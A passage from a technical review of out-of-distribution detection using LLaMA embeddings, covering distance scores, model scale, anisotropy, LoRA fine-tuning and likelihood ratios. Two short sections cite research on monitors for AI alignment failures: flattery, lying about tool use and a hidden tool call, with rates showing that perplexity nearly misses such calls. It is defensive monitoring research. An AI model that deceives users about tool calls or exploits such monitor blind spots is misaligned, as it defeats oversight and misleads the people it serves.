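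The reference texts come from each dataset's validation split, so they are few: 1,876 newsgroup posts, 872 film-review sentences, and only about 150 queries for each CLINC150 domain. LLaMA-7B's embeddings have 4,096 coordinates and the 65B model's have 8,192. Because there are always fewer reference texts than coordinates, the covariance matrix never has an inverse. Zhou and colleagues instead use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions where the reference texts vary and ignores all others.

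Liu and colleagues also appear to use a pseudo-inverse. In a later test with one reference text per class, the covariance matrix is zero and their Mahalanobis AUROC is exactly 0.5. A pseudo-inverse would produce this result by giving every text a score of zero. On CLINC150, the Mahalanobis score therefore probably uses at most about 150 of LLaMA-7B's 4,096 directions.

### Text from other datasets

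Both distance scores have an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every size. With SST-2 as the reference set, Mahalanobis distance ranges from 0.991 to 0.994 and cosine distance from 0.990 to 0.991. With 20 Newsgroups, Mahalanobis distance ranges from 0.995 to 1.000 and cosine distance from 0.993 to 0.999. FPR95 is below 1% in all 16 cases. The 7B model's scores are already so close to perfect that a larger model has little room to improve, so these tests can't show whether size matters.

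The few remaining errors come more from unusual in-distribution texts than from OOD ones. When the threshold accepts 95% of SST-2 sentences, LLaMA-7B with Mahalanobis distance accepts no OOD texts, yet its AUROC is 0.991. The 0.009 shortfall from a perfect AUROC must come from the 5% of SST-2 sentences above the threshold, some of which score higher than some OOD texts.

The output-based scores do badly. On 20 Newsgroups, maximum softmax probability ranges from 0.441 to 0.622 and energy from 0.491 to 0.571, which is close to guessing. On SST-2, energy with LLaMA-7B is 0.368, so the OOD texts usually score as more familiar than the film reviews. This is unsurprising, since without fine-tuning the model has not been trained to answer a newsgroup post with its topic.

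### Unseen intents from the same domain

The table gives AUROC for the near-OOD tests, with FPR95 in percent in brackets.

| Model | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.896 (56.8) | 0.891 (58.7) | 0.895 (68.0) | 0.887 (73.8) |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.905 (40.8) | 0.903 (51.4) | 0.942 (48.5) | 0.922 (73.0) |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.895 (47.2) | 0.910 (42.4) | 0.926 (45.8) | 0.928 (52.3) |
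| LLaMA-65B | 0.951 (25.5) | 0.956 (20.0) | 0.959 (18.2) | 0.976 (7.6) |

LLaMA-7B accepts more than half of the unseen intents despite an AUROC of about 0.89. Liu and colleagues conclude that only the 65B model is satisfactory without fine-tuning. That seems right for travel queries with cosine distance but too favorable for banking queries, where the best detector still accepts one unseen query in five.

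With cosine distance, AUROC rises with each increase in model size in both domains. On banking queries, it rises by 0.012 from 7B to 13B, 0.007 from 13B to 30B and 0.046 from 30B to 65B, so the last step accounts for 71% of the total gain. On travel queries, the corresponding gains are 0.035, 0.006 and 0.048, and the last step accounts for 54%. With Mahalanobis distance, AUROC falls from 13B to 30B in both domains, and the largest gain on travel queries comes between 7B and 13B.

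The AUROC dips at 30B, of 0.010 and 0.016, may be noise. Each run tests about 225 known and 225 unknown queries, so an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.015 by the standard formula. Averaging five runs reduces this error, but by less than usual because all five draw on the same 450 queries. On travel queries, FPR95 improves slightly at 30B.

If the dip is real, it is probably caused by the covariance matrix and not the embeddings, because cosine distance improves a little between the same two models. The embeddings grow from 5,120 to 6,656 coordinates while the reference set stays at about 150 queries, and estimating a covariance matrix from so few texts is known to be difficult. This can't fully explain the dip, since Mahalanobis distance recovers at 65B with even more coordinates. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026)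 tests corrected versions of the matrix for detectors with only five or ten examples per intent.

### What four sizes can show about scale

The jump at 65B is harder to dismiss. In both domains, cosine AUROC rises by about three times the standard error of a single run. The output-based scores, which don't use the embeddings' geometry, hardly change between 13B and 30B but rise by 0.09 to 0.10 in each domain at 65B, so a quirk of one distance formula would not explain the pattern.

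More pretraining data is probably not the cause either. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports 1.0 trillion training tokens for the 7B and 13B models and 1.4 trillion for the 30B model (which the paper calls 33B and which has 32.5 billion parameters) and the 65B model. The two larger models also used half the learning rate. The step from 13B to 30B combines a larger model with 40% more data but brings the smallest gains in the table. Between 30B and 65B, the number of parameters doubles while the data and the learning rate stay the same.

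General ability doesn't follow the same curve. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, Touvron and colleagues' models answered 50.0%, 56.6%, 65.1% and 68.2% correctly without examples, in order of size. The last increase in size made the smallest difference on TriviaQA but the largest for unseen intents, so a developer could not have used TriviaQA scores to predict which LLaMA model would separate bank queries best.

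Still, the 30B and 65B models each come from a single training run, so it is unknown how much near-OOD detection varies between models of the same size. Liu and colleagues also tested no model smaller than 7B, and all their near-OOD queries come from one dataset. The results for the four model sizes could fit a steady improvement with some noise about as well as a threshold somewhere above 30B. Barkley and colleagues later saw label-free detection improve as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which supports an effect of scale but not a threshold at 65B.

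The improvement requires more hardware. Liu and colleagues ran the 7B and 13B models on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor each, the 30B model on two and the 65B model on four. At 16 bits per weight, the 65B model's weights take up about 130 gigabytes. Quantization to 8 bits, which rounds each weight to one of 256 levels, would halve that and fit them on a single processor, but Liu and colleagues found that it somewhat reduced detection performance.

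### LLaMA compared with RoBERTa

To find out whether LLaMA improves on encoders, Liu and colleagues compared the 7B model with RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters. They ran the frozen RoBERTa themselves and took the far-OOD figures for the fine-tuned version from Zhou and colleagues. The table again gives AUROC, with FPR95 in percent in brackets where available.

| Reference set and score | RoBERTa-large, frozen | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | LLaMA-7B, frozen |
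|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, Mahalanobis | 0.971 (15.2) | 0.969 (18.3) | 0.991 (0.0) |
| SST-2, cosine | 0.919 (41.4) | 0.962 (23.6) | 0.990 (0.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups, Mahalanobis | 0.998 (0.2) | 0.983 (7.3) | 0.997 (0.0) |
| 20 Newsgroups, cosine | 0.998 (0.2) | 0.978 (10.7) | 0.998 (0.0) |
| CLINC150 banking, Mahalanobis | – | 0.821 | 0.896 (56.8) |

On 20 Newsgroups, frozen LLaMA-7B does no better than frozen RoBERTa-large, although it is about 19 times larger. On SST-2, the difference is large enough to matter in practice. RoBERTa-large accepts 15% of the foreign texts with its better score, and LLaMA-7B accepts none. SST-2 was also the reference set on which frozen RoBERTa-base fell well short of perfect in Chen and colleagues' tests, so LLaMA's advantage appears where the smaller encoder was weaker.

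The fine-tuned figures come from ordinary cross-entropy training, and encoders can do better. With Zhou and colleagues' margin-based contrastive training, RoBERTa-large reached 0.999 on SST-2, above every frozen LLaMA model. In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), combining hidden states differently also raised fine-tuned RoBERTa-large's score on 20 Newsgroups by 2.9 points, to 0.9997. On SST-2 it reached 0.975, still behind LLaMA-7B.

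The banking result is more interesting because a frozen model beats a fine-tuned one at the kind of detection where fine-tuning had helped RoBERTa most. The fine-tuned RoBERTa's 0.821 is far below the 0.984 that Podolskiy and colleagues obtained by the same general method on CLINC150's out-of-scope queries. One reason is that the unseen banking intents are much closer to the known ones than CLINC150's out-of-scope queries are to its intents. Another may be that Podolskiy and colleagues trained on 150 intents, while training on seven or eight does little to teach a model the distinctions that would set other intents apart.

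Frozen RoBERTa is the natural comparison for a frozen LLaMA, but Liu and colleagues give no near-OOD result for it. Chen and colleagues' results on other datasets suggest that frozen RoBERTa would do worse than the fine-tuned version. If so, LLaMA's lead over frozen RoBERTa would be wider than 0.075, but this is a guess, since nobody reports that case here.

Even with that figure, the comparison couldn't show why LLaMA does better, because the two models differ in many ways. LLaMA is larger, and Meta drew its training text from about 4.7 terabytes of sources, including code, scientific papers and question-and-answer sites, compared with about 160 gigabytes for RoBERTa. The models also differ in their training objective and in the token that supplies the embedding, and LLaMA-7B's embeddings have four times as many coordinates.

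Evidence from encoders suggests that pretraining can matter more than size. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four encoders and averaged the Mahalanobis AUROC over their four reference sets. RoBERTa-base scored 98.4 and RoBERTa-large 98.5, while BERT-large scored 97.7 despite being almost three times the size of RoBERTa-base. RoBERTa and BERT have nearly the same architecture but different pretraining data and recipes. Part of LLaMA's advantage could likewise come from its data, but the results don't separate the effect of data from the effects of size or the training objective.

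The choice of layer adds further uncertainty. In *VI-OOD* (Zhan, Liu and Wu, 2024), the same research group reports that the middle layers of a RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned on SST-2 detect newsgroup posts better than the last layer on all four scores. The best results came from layers 9 to 13 of 24. Comparing the models at one conventional layer may therefore put either at a disadvantage.

### The isotropy explanation

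Liu and colleagues explain the success of cosine distance by the directions in which LLaMA's embeddings point. Embeddings are isotropic when they spread evenly in all directions and anisotropic when they crowd into a narrow cone. In a narrow cone every pair of texts has a high cosine similarity, so it would seem hard to tell related texts from unrelated ones. To measure this, Liu and colleagues take the average cosine similarity over all pairs of different texts:

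$$A = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\left|\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos\big(h(x_i),h(x_j)\big)\right|$$

For RoBERTa-large, the average cosine $A$ is 0.999 on CLINC150 as a whole and on each of the two domains, which corresponds to an angle of about 2.5°. For LLaMA-7B, $A$ is 0.47 on the whole dataset, 0.55 on banking queries and 0.53 on travel queries, which correspond to angles of 56° to 62°. Liu and colleagues conclude that LLaMA's embeddings are isotropic.

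LLaMA's embeddings are much less anisotropic than RoBERTa's, but they are not isotropic. The cosine between random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016, so a value of 0.47 is about 30 standard deviations from the mean. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) makes the same comparison for several kinds of models and finds that their average cosines would be very unlikely in isotropic data. Some of the similarity in LLaMA must reflect content, since queries about banking resemble one another and the average cosine is lower across all of CLINC150 than within one domain. A measurement on unrelated texts would have better separated the effect of content from that of anisotropy.

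The frozen results also fit the explanation poorly. If isotropy favoured cosine distance, cosine distance should beat Mahalanobis distance in LLaMA. Across the four reference sets and four model sizes, Mahalanobis distance has the higher AUROC in ten cases and cosine distance in five, with one tie. Most differences are tiny. At 7B, the only size for which Liu and colleagues publish a value of $A$, cosine distance does slightly worse on both near-OOD sets.

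Cosine distance does lead on both at 30B and 65B, but this could simply be because reference texts are scarce. These models have the most coordinates, so the same 150 or so reference queries cover a smaller share of them. That could favor cosine distance, which needs only one similar reference text and no covariance matrix. Repeating the test with CLINC150's 100 training queries per intent, instead of the 20 validation queries, would help show whether this is the reason.

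Nor can isotropy easily account for LLaMA's lead over RoBERTa. LLaMA-7B leads on SST-2 and on banking queries with Mahalanobis distance too, and that score already corrects for a shared mean and uneven spread, so a narrow cone should cost it little. (With a pseudo-inverse the correction is incomplete.)

RoBERTa-large itself is a counterexample on 20 Newsgroups, where cosine distance reaches 0.998 in spite of the average cosine of 0.999. A simple model shows how that is possible. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a long vector $m$, the same for every text, and a short vector $r_i$ of its own at right angles to $m$. If $\lVert m\rVert^2 = 999$ and every $r_i$ has length 1, then

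$$\cos(h_i,h_j) = \frac{999 + r_i\cdot r_j}{1000}$$

Two unrelated texts with $r_i\cdot r_j = 0$ have a cosine of 0.999, and two closely related ones with $r_i\cdot r_j = 0.8$ have a cosine of 0.9998. The shared vector compresses the cosines into a narrow range but keeps their order, and AUROC depends only on the order.

When the individual vectors differ in length, a long shared vector does change the ranking somewhat. Cosine distance is then approximately

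$$1-\cos(h_i,h_j) \approx \frac{\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert^2}{2\lVert m\rVert^2}$$

so it ranks texts almost as ordinary Euclidean distance would, with the same weakness when embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. This may be what happens to frozen RoBERTa-large on SST-2, where cosine distance reaches 0.919 and Mahalanobis distance 0.971. That gap is the best evidence for Liu and colleagues' view that geometry matters to cosine distance, but the average cosine alone doesn't predict it, since RoBERTa-large shows no such gap on 20 Newsgroups.

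### Anisotropy in other decoder-only models

The claim that large language models in general have isotropic embeddings has not held up. Later measurements suggest that low anisotropy is a trait of LLaMA and a few related or similar models. Papers still repeat the general claim, however. *Trust The Typical* (2026), for example, cites Liu and colleagues for it and builds a detector of unsafe prompts partly on that premise.

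*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found substantial anisotropy in the decoder-only models GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B, but much less in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last token's hidden states across different prompts, which is close to what Liu and colleagues measured. The average cosine similarity was about 0.2 for a Llama model and a Mistral model, but about 0.8 for Pythia, another decoder-only family.

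Some recent models are nearly as anisotropic as RoBERTa-large. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports average cosines between random hidden states of 0.95 for BLOOM-7.1B and 0.99 for both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, all decoder-only models of roughly LLaMA-7B's size. Even a close relative of LLaMA can be strongly anisotropic on another kind of text. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), CodeLlama's average cosine on computer code was at least 0.74 at every layer.

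These figures are not fully comparable, because the texts and layers differ. Holmström and colleagues found that anisotropy drops sharply in the last two layers. Liu and colleagues measured it at the last layer, which may have made LLaMA-7B look more isotropic than it is in earlier layers. They plotted embeddings from the second-to-last layer, and the group's 2024 follow-up also uses that layer for its cosine distances. If the 2023 detector used it too, the anisotropy figures describe different embeddings from the ones the detector used.

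The direction of attention may affect anisotropy, but it can't by itself explain the contrast between RoBERTa and LLaMA. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) let every position in a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model attend to words on both sides, as in an encoder, and similarity between words rose in all layers. But GPT-2, like LLaMA, attends only to the left, and *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found strong anisotropy in it.

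That paper also shows that one to three of the 768 coordinates supplied most of the average cosine in the most anisotropic layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In one layer with an average cosine of 0.885, a single coordinate accounted for 76% of it. A very large value in one coordinate can make the cosine similarity between all embeddings high, even though the other 767 coordinates may still separate the texts well. Mahalanobis distance largely avoids this problem.

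Two models can also have the same average cosine but very different spreads. Holmström and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.99 for both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-8B, two directions contain 98% of the variance at the layer where the languages overlap most, while in OPT-6.7B it takes 3,477 directions to reach 98%. The average cosine mainly reflects how far the whole cloud of embeddings lies from the origin, and is a poor measure of the cloud's shape, which a detector has to rely on.

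Comparing model families would test the isotropy explanation more directly than comparing LLaMA with RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues also ran OPT and Llama 2, but they published anisotropy values only for LLaMA-7B and RoBERTa-large. If cosine distance works about as well in OPT-6.7B as in LLaMA-7B, a low average cosine can't be what makes it work. Some evidence of this kind already exists for Mahalanobis distance, since Barkley and colleagues detected unfamiliar text well with frozen Qwen3 models, though these were smaller than the 8B model that Holmström and colleagues measured.

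It isn't clear that isotropy is desirable. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) varied the isotropy of several language models during fine-tuning and found that the less isotropic versions did better on their tasks. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) suggests that anisotropy may come from a useful reduction in the number of dimensions a model relies on. Neither paper concerns OOD detection, but both cast doubt on the assumption that a narrow cone is a defect that larger models have fixed.

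An experiment that needs less compute would keep RoBERTa-large and reduce its anisotropy by subtracting the mean of the reference embeddings from every embedding. This removes the shared vector, and Holmström and colleagues found that it removes much of the anisotropy in decoder-only models. If anisotropy limits the AUROC of cosine distance on SST-2, the subtraction should raise it from 0.919 towards the 0.990 of LLaMA-7B. If the AUROC doesn't change, the difference between the two models lies in what their embeddings encode.

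## Fine-tuning LLaMA on the reference task

Frozen LLaMA-7B accepted more than half of the unseen banking intents, and even the 65B model accepted one in five. Liu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the 7B model to classify the known intents. Fine-tuning had helped RoBERTa detect new classes but made it worse at detecting text from other datasets. In LLaMA-7B, it improved detection of unseen intents about as much as moving to the 65B model did, and detection of text from other datasets hardly changed.

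### Generative and discriminative fine-tuning

Discriminative fine-tuning turns a decoder-only model into an ordinary classifier. A new layer with one output per class replaces the layer that computes next-token probabilities. Generative fine-tuning keeps the original output layer and teaches the model to write the name of the class. Liu and colleagues place each text in a template that marks where the input ends and the output starts. If the class name has the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$, the loss for a text $x$ is

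$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

The loss excludes the tokens of the text, so fine-tuning trains the model only to name the intents of bank queries, not to predict the queries themselves.

To save memory, Liu and colleagues leave LLaMA's own weights alone and use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Next to a weight matrix $W$, LoRA adds two small trainable matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that an input $v$ produces

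$$Wv + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAv$$

$A$ reduces the 4,096 coordinates of $v$ to $r = 16$, and $B$ expands them back to 4,096. The constant $\alpha$, also 16, sets the strength of the addition. With such pairs on four matrices in each of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers, training adjusts about 17 million weights, or 0.25% of the model.

Liu and colleagues train for up to 50 epochs and report results from the epoch with the best accuracy on held-out familiar texts. Choosing the epoch this way requires no OOD examples.

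### Results with all the training data

The table gives AUROC, with FPR95 in percent in brackets. All figures are for LLaMA.

| Reference set | 7B frozen, Mahalanobis | 7B fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | 7B frozen, cosine | 7B fine-tuned, cosine | 65B frozen, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.991 (0.0) | 0.993 (0.4) | 0.990 (0.6) | 0.993 (0.5) | 0.990 (0.7) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.997 (0.0) | 0.995 (0.3) | 0.998 (0.0) | 0.993 (0.7) | 0.999 (0.0) |
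| CLINC150 banking | 0.896 (56.8) | 0.958 (23.1) | 0.891 (58.7) | 0.964 (14.7) | 0.956 (20.0) |
| CLINC150 travel | 0.895 (68.0) | 0.980 (4.5) | 0.887 (73.8) | 0.978 (4.9) | 0.976 (7.6) |

Fine-tuning makes it easier to tell known and unseen intents apart. On travel queries, the cosine detector accepts 74% of unseen intents before fine-tuning and 5% after. On text from other datasets, AUROC changes by at most 0.005.

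With cosine distance, the frozen 65B model trails the fine-tuned 7B model by 0.008 on banking queries and 0.002 on travel queries. Both differences are smaller than the standard error of a single run, which is about 0.01. A developer can therefore detect unfamiliar queries about as well by fine-tuning the 7B model on labelled queries as by using a frozen model almost ten times larger, but the frozen model doesn't need retraining when the bank adds an intent. Liu and colleagues publish no fine-tuned results for the larger models, so it is unknown whether combining fine-tuning with a larger model would improve detection further.

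Fine-tuning improves the output-based scores most, because it teaches the model which class names to write. On SST-2, the energy score's AUROC rises from 0.368 to 0.961. The energy score still performs worse than both distance scores on every reference set.

Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large does much worse on banking queries, scoring 0.793 with cosine distance. When the known intents included asking for a bank balance, RoBERTa usually accepted queries about bills, such as "what are my bills this month". LLaMA mostly rejected these but accepted "what is the balance on my bills".

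Results from two other decoder-only models help test the isotropy explanation. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B reached 0.970 on banking queries with cosine distance and OPT-6.7B reached 0.932, both slightly higher than with Mahalanobis distance. Without fine-tuning, OPT-6.7B had an average cosine of 0.99 but still nearly matched LLaMA-7B on SST-2 with cosine distance (0.983 against 0.990), so cosine distance evidently doesn't need a low average cosine to work well.

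The apparent gain from fine-tuning depends on the frozen baseline, which varies between studies. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested frozen Llama 2 7B on CLINC150's banking and travel queries with different splits. Cosine distance scored 0.534 and 0.636, and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.799 and 0.861. Llama 2 7B is closely related to LLaMA-7B, so most of the gap between these scores and Liu and colleagues' 0.89 probably comes from differences in protocol.

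Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the frozen hidden states of one selected layer to separate supported from unsupported queries. It scored almost 1 on both domains. On Banking77, a harder set of banking intents, it scored 0.958, compared with 0.671 for Mahalanobis distance. The frozen model already encodes much of the distinction, and fine-tuning may mainly rearrange the embeddings so that a plain distance can use it. However, comparing the classifier with a distance score is unfair because the classifier was trained on OOD examples. Li and colleagues name no separate source for these examples in the intent tests, so the examples probably came from the same unsupported intents as the test queries.

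### Detection during training

In Liu and colleagues' training curves, nearly all the scores improve as the model becomes more accurate on the known classes. With prolonged training, detection can get worse again, mainly for the output-based scores on text from other datasets. This happens both with the full training set and with one example per class.

Liu and colleagues also tried discriminative fine-tuning, replacing LLaMA's output layer with a classifier and training on SST-2. All four scores performed worse than with generative fine-tuning, and the distance scores suffered most. They argue that generative fine-tuning disturbs the embeddings less because writing a class name is close to what the model did in pretraining. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) repeats this explanation. In Liu and colleagues' plots of the generatively tuned model, texts of the same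 class cluster together, while OOD texts stay well apart from all the classes.

The explanation is plausible, but the direct comparison covers only one dataset with two classes. The result could also have a narrower cause, the random starting weights of the new classification layer. The first updates pass through this layer and may distort the embeddings before it has learned anything useful. Chen and colleagues found that training the new layer alone before the rest of the network reduced the damage in RoBERTa, which fits this account. Repeating this experiment on LLaMA would help separate the effect of the objective from that of the random starting weights.

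### One example per class

Liu and colleagues also limited both the training set and the reference set to one, five or ten texts per class. With one text per class, the SST-2 detector measures distances from just two sentences. Each cell gives AUROC with Mahalanobis distance, then with cosine distance.

| Reference set | 1 per class | 5 per class | 10 per class | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.500 / 0.954 | 0.878 / 0.973 | 0.967 / 0.991 | 0.993 / 0.993 |
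| 20 Newsgroups | 0.500 / 0.991 | 0.983 / 0.991 | 0.992 / 0.996 | 0.995 / 0.993 |
| CLINC150 banking | 0.500 / 0.905 | 0.863 / 0.962 | 0.937 / 0.968 | 0.958 / 0.964 |
| CLINC150 travel | 0.500 / 0.910 | 0.897 / 0.974 | 0.975 / 0.982 | 0.980 / 0.978 |

Mahalanobis distance fails completely with one example because the class mean is then the example itself, so there is no variation to scale distances by, whereas cosine distance needs only one similar reference text.

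With $k$ texts in each of $C$ classes, the covariance matrix captures variation in at most $C(k-1)$ directions. At five texts per class, that is 8 of the 4,096 directions for SST-2 and 80 for 20 Newsgroups. If the detector ignores the remaining directions, as a pseudo-inverse does, it misses any differences between OOD and in-distribution texts in those directions. This would explain why Mahalanobis distance recovers so much faster on 20 Newsgroups (0.983) than on SST-2 (0.878).

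With ten examples per class, cosine distance matches or slightly exceeds its full-data results on three of the four reference sets. After training on one example per class, just two sentences, LLaMA classified SST-2 with 53.5% accuracy, barely better than guessing, yet cosine distance still reached 0.954. The ability to tell film reviews from other text must therefore come from pretraining. Liu and colleagues give no results for a frozen model with equally few reference texts, so we can't tell how much the fine-tuning added.

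### Why fine-tuning hurt RoBERTa more than LLaMA

Fine-tuning helped both models detect new classes, so the results there don't conflict. On text from other datasets, it hurt RoBERTa badly but barely hurt LLaMA-7B.

The training objective explains part of the difference, because discriminative fine-tuning also hurt detection in LLaMA. Using a larger model therefore doesn't fully prevent the harm. But Uppaal and colleagues also trained all of RoBERTa's weights, while Liu and colleagues trained LoRA matrices with 0.25% as many weights as LLaMA. No one has reported generative fine-tuning of all of LLaMA's weights on these datasets, so LoRA may explain part of the effect attributed to the objective.

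The kind of shift also matters. RoBERTa declined most under a background shift, from IMDB to SST-2. Liu and colleagues claim that generative fine-tuning solves the problem, but they did not test it on this kind of shift.

A test on a newer model shows that discriminative fine-tuning can even improve a distance score. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava et al., 2026) trained Gemma 2 9B with a classification layer to label conversations as safe or unsafe, then tested it on seven kinds of bad behaviour missing from the training data, such as extreme flattery and lying about tool use. With a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the classifier alone detected 38.8% of the bad conversations. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised this to 39.4% with embeddings from the frozen model and to 44.8% with embeddings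 from the fine-tuned classifier.

The gain appeared only with the last token's hidden state, to which the classification layer is attached. Averaging over all tokens gave 39.3% with both the frozen and the fine-tuned embeddings. The fine-tuned model was still sensitive to background features. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the combined detector flagged 98.4% of them, while the classifier alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set reduced the combined detector's rate to 7.6%.

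These results don't directly contradict Liu and colleagues, because Feng and colleagues didn't run the same distance test on a generative version. But they show that a classification layer doesn't necessarily ruin the embeddings. The unfamiliar conversations also resemble the training data more than film reviews resemble newsgroup posts, so the gain fits the pattern that fine-tuning helps most with near-OOD text.

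### Perplexity and the likelihood ratio

A decoder-only model can also score a text by how well it predicts the text, without using embeddings. Perplexity averages over the $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A model fine-tuned on bank queries may still have low perplexity on other text, because some text is easy to predict wherever it appears. A common phrase about the weather may have lower perplexity than a genuine query full of names and account numbers.

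In Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, the proposed remedy is to compare the fine-tuned model with its pretrained original. The score is

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

and a higher value means less familiar text. Fine-tuning here means training on the reference texts themselves, with no class names, so the method is label-free.

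Suppose a bank query has an average log-probability per token of −4 under the pretrained model and −2 under the fine-tuned one, and a phrase about the weather has −2 under both. The fine-tuned model's perplexity is $e^2$, or about 7.4, for both texts, so perplexity can't separate them. The logarithm of the ratio of pretrained to fine-tuned likelihood is −2 per token for the bank query and 0 for the weather phrase. The weather phrase has the higher ratio, which marks it as less familiar.

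Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with LoRA. With 20 Newsgroups as the reference set and Llama 2 7B as the model, the raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008 for SST-2 and 0.002 for Multi30K. Almost every film-review sentence and image caption got a higher likelihood than the newsgroup posts. The likelihood of a text is a product of one probability per token, so short texts get higher values regardless of topic. The likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 1.000 on both datasets.

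Text length can also affect the ratio. Fine-tuning makes each token of a familiar text somewhat more likely, and these gains add up, so a long newsgroup post gets a much lower score than a short one. This helps the ratio detect unfamiliar text when 20 Newsgroups is the reference set. Length does not fully explain the results, though, because the ratio also scored 1.000 against IMDB, whose reviews are long too. Frozen RoBERTa-base had already reached at least 0.99 on all these pairs, so the ratio had little room to improve on it.

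The next table gives AUROC for detecting OOD requests to digital assistants. Zhang and colleagues reran Podolskiy and colleagues' method, which uses intent labels, on the same splits.

| Reference set | Likelihood, Llama 2 7B | Likelihood ratio, Llama 2 7B | Mahalanobis distance with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

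On CLINC150 the ratio's FPR95 is 38%, compared with 9% for the method with labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help more there because CLINC150 has 150 known intents, while SNIPS has five in this test. Style may be another reason, because CLINC150's out-of-scope queries read like its in-scope ones, and fine-tuning on the in-scope queries probably raises the likelihood of both. A larger model, Llama 2 13B, scored 0.915, which was no improvement.

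The ratio can also cancel a useful signal. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ordinary text messages and treated spam as OOD. The raw likelihood scored 0.960 and the ratio only 0.866. Spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, which makes their messages improbable under both the pretrained and fine-tuned models. On Enron's emails, the ratio did better, scoring 0.991 to the likelihood's 0.721.

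Unfamiliar questions were harder to detect when they were put to a specialised chatbot. For MetaMath-7B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio computed on the question alone scored 0.214 at telling general-knowledge questions from problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the model answer before computing the ratio. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, for example, MetaMath calculated that 60% of the states have them. On the same test, the ratio scored 0.638 for the answer alone and 0.739 for the answer given the question. With a legal chatbot, however, the answer given the question scored as low as 0.005 on everyday physical questions, while the answer alone scored 0.992. The answer alone was the most dependable, but with a 13B version of MetaMath it scored 0.496 on school-level problems, no better than guessing.

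Perplexity also works poorly on long texts that go wrong in only a few places. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict safe conversations and used its perplexity as a second detector. Flattering replies contain many unusual words, and adding perplexity to the classifier raised the share caught from 49.9% to 58.6%. In one deceptive conversation, a user asked for a pizza and the assistant called a mortgage calculator. Few tokens in such a conversation are surprising, and perplexity averages over all of them, so the surprising ones have little effect. Adding perplexity lowered the share of hidden tool calls caught from 2.8% to 0.1%.

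### Embeddings from the LoRA matrices

After training, developers usually merge LoRA's product $BA$ into the original weights, which makes the model faster to run. Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond fine-tuning*, keep the matrices separate and use the short vector $Av$ as a source of embeddings. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with LoRA on two matrices in each of the 32 layers. For each token they joined the short vectors from all layers, then averaged over the tokens. (They give the size of the embedding as 2,048, but 32 layers times two matrices times their stated rank of 16 is 1,024.)

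The OOD questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The table gives AUROC, with Mahalanobis distance for both kinds of embedding.

| OOD subject | Perplexity | Last layer | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 0.651 | 0.428 | 0.814 |
| Anatomy | 0.383 | 0.312 | 0.733 |
| College biology | 0.654 | 0.774 | 0.890 |
| Computer science | 0.587 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Professional law | 0.712 | 0.999 | 0.994 |

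Perplexity is weak even on computer science, where both distance scores are nearly perfect. The last layer ranks anatomy questions backwards, as more familiar than unseen questions from MedMCQA itself. That can happen even if the anatomy questions have a different average embedding. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, splits a group's average squared Mahalanobis distance into two parts:

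$$(\nu-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu) + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C)$$

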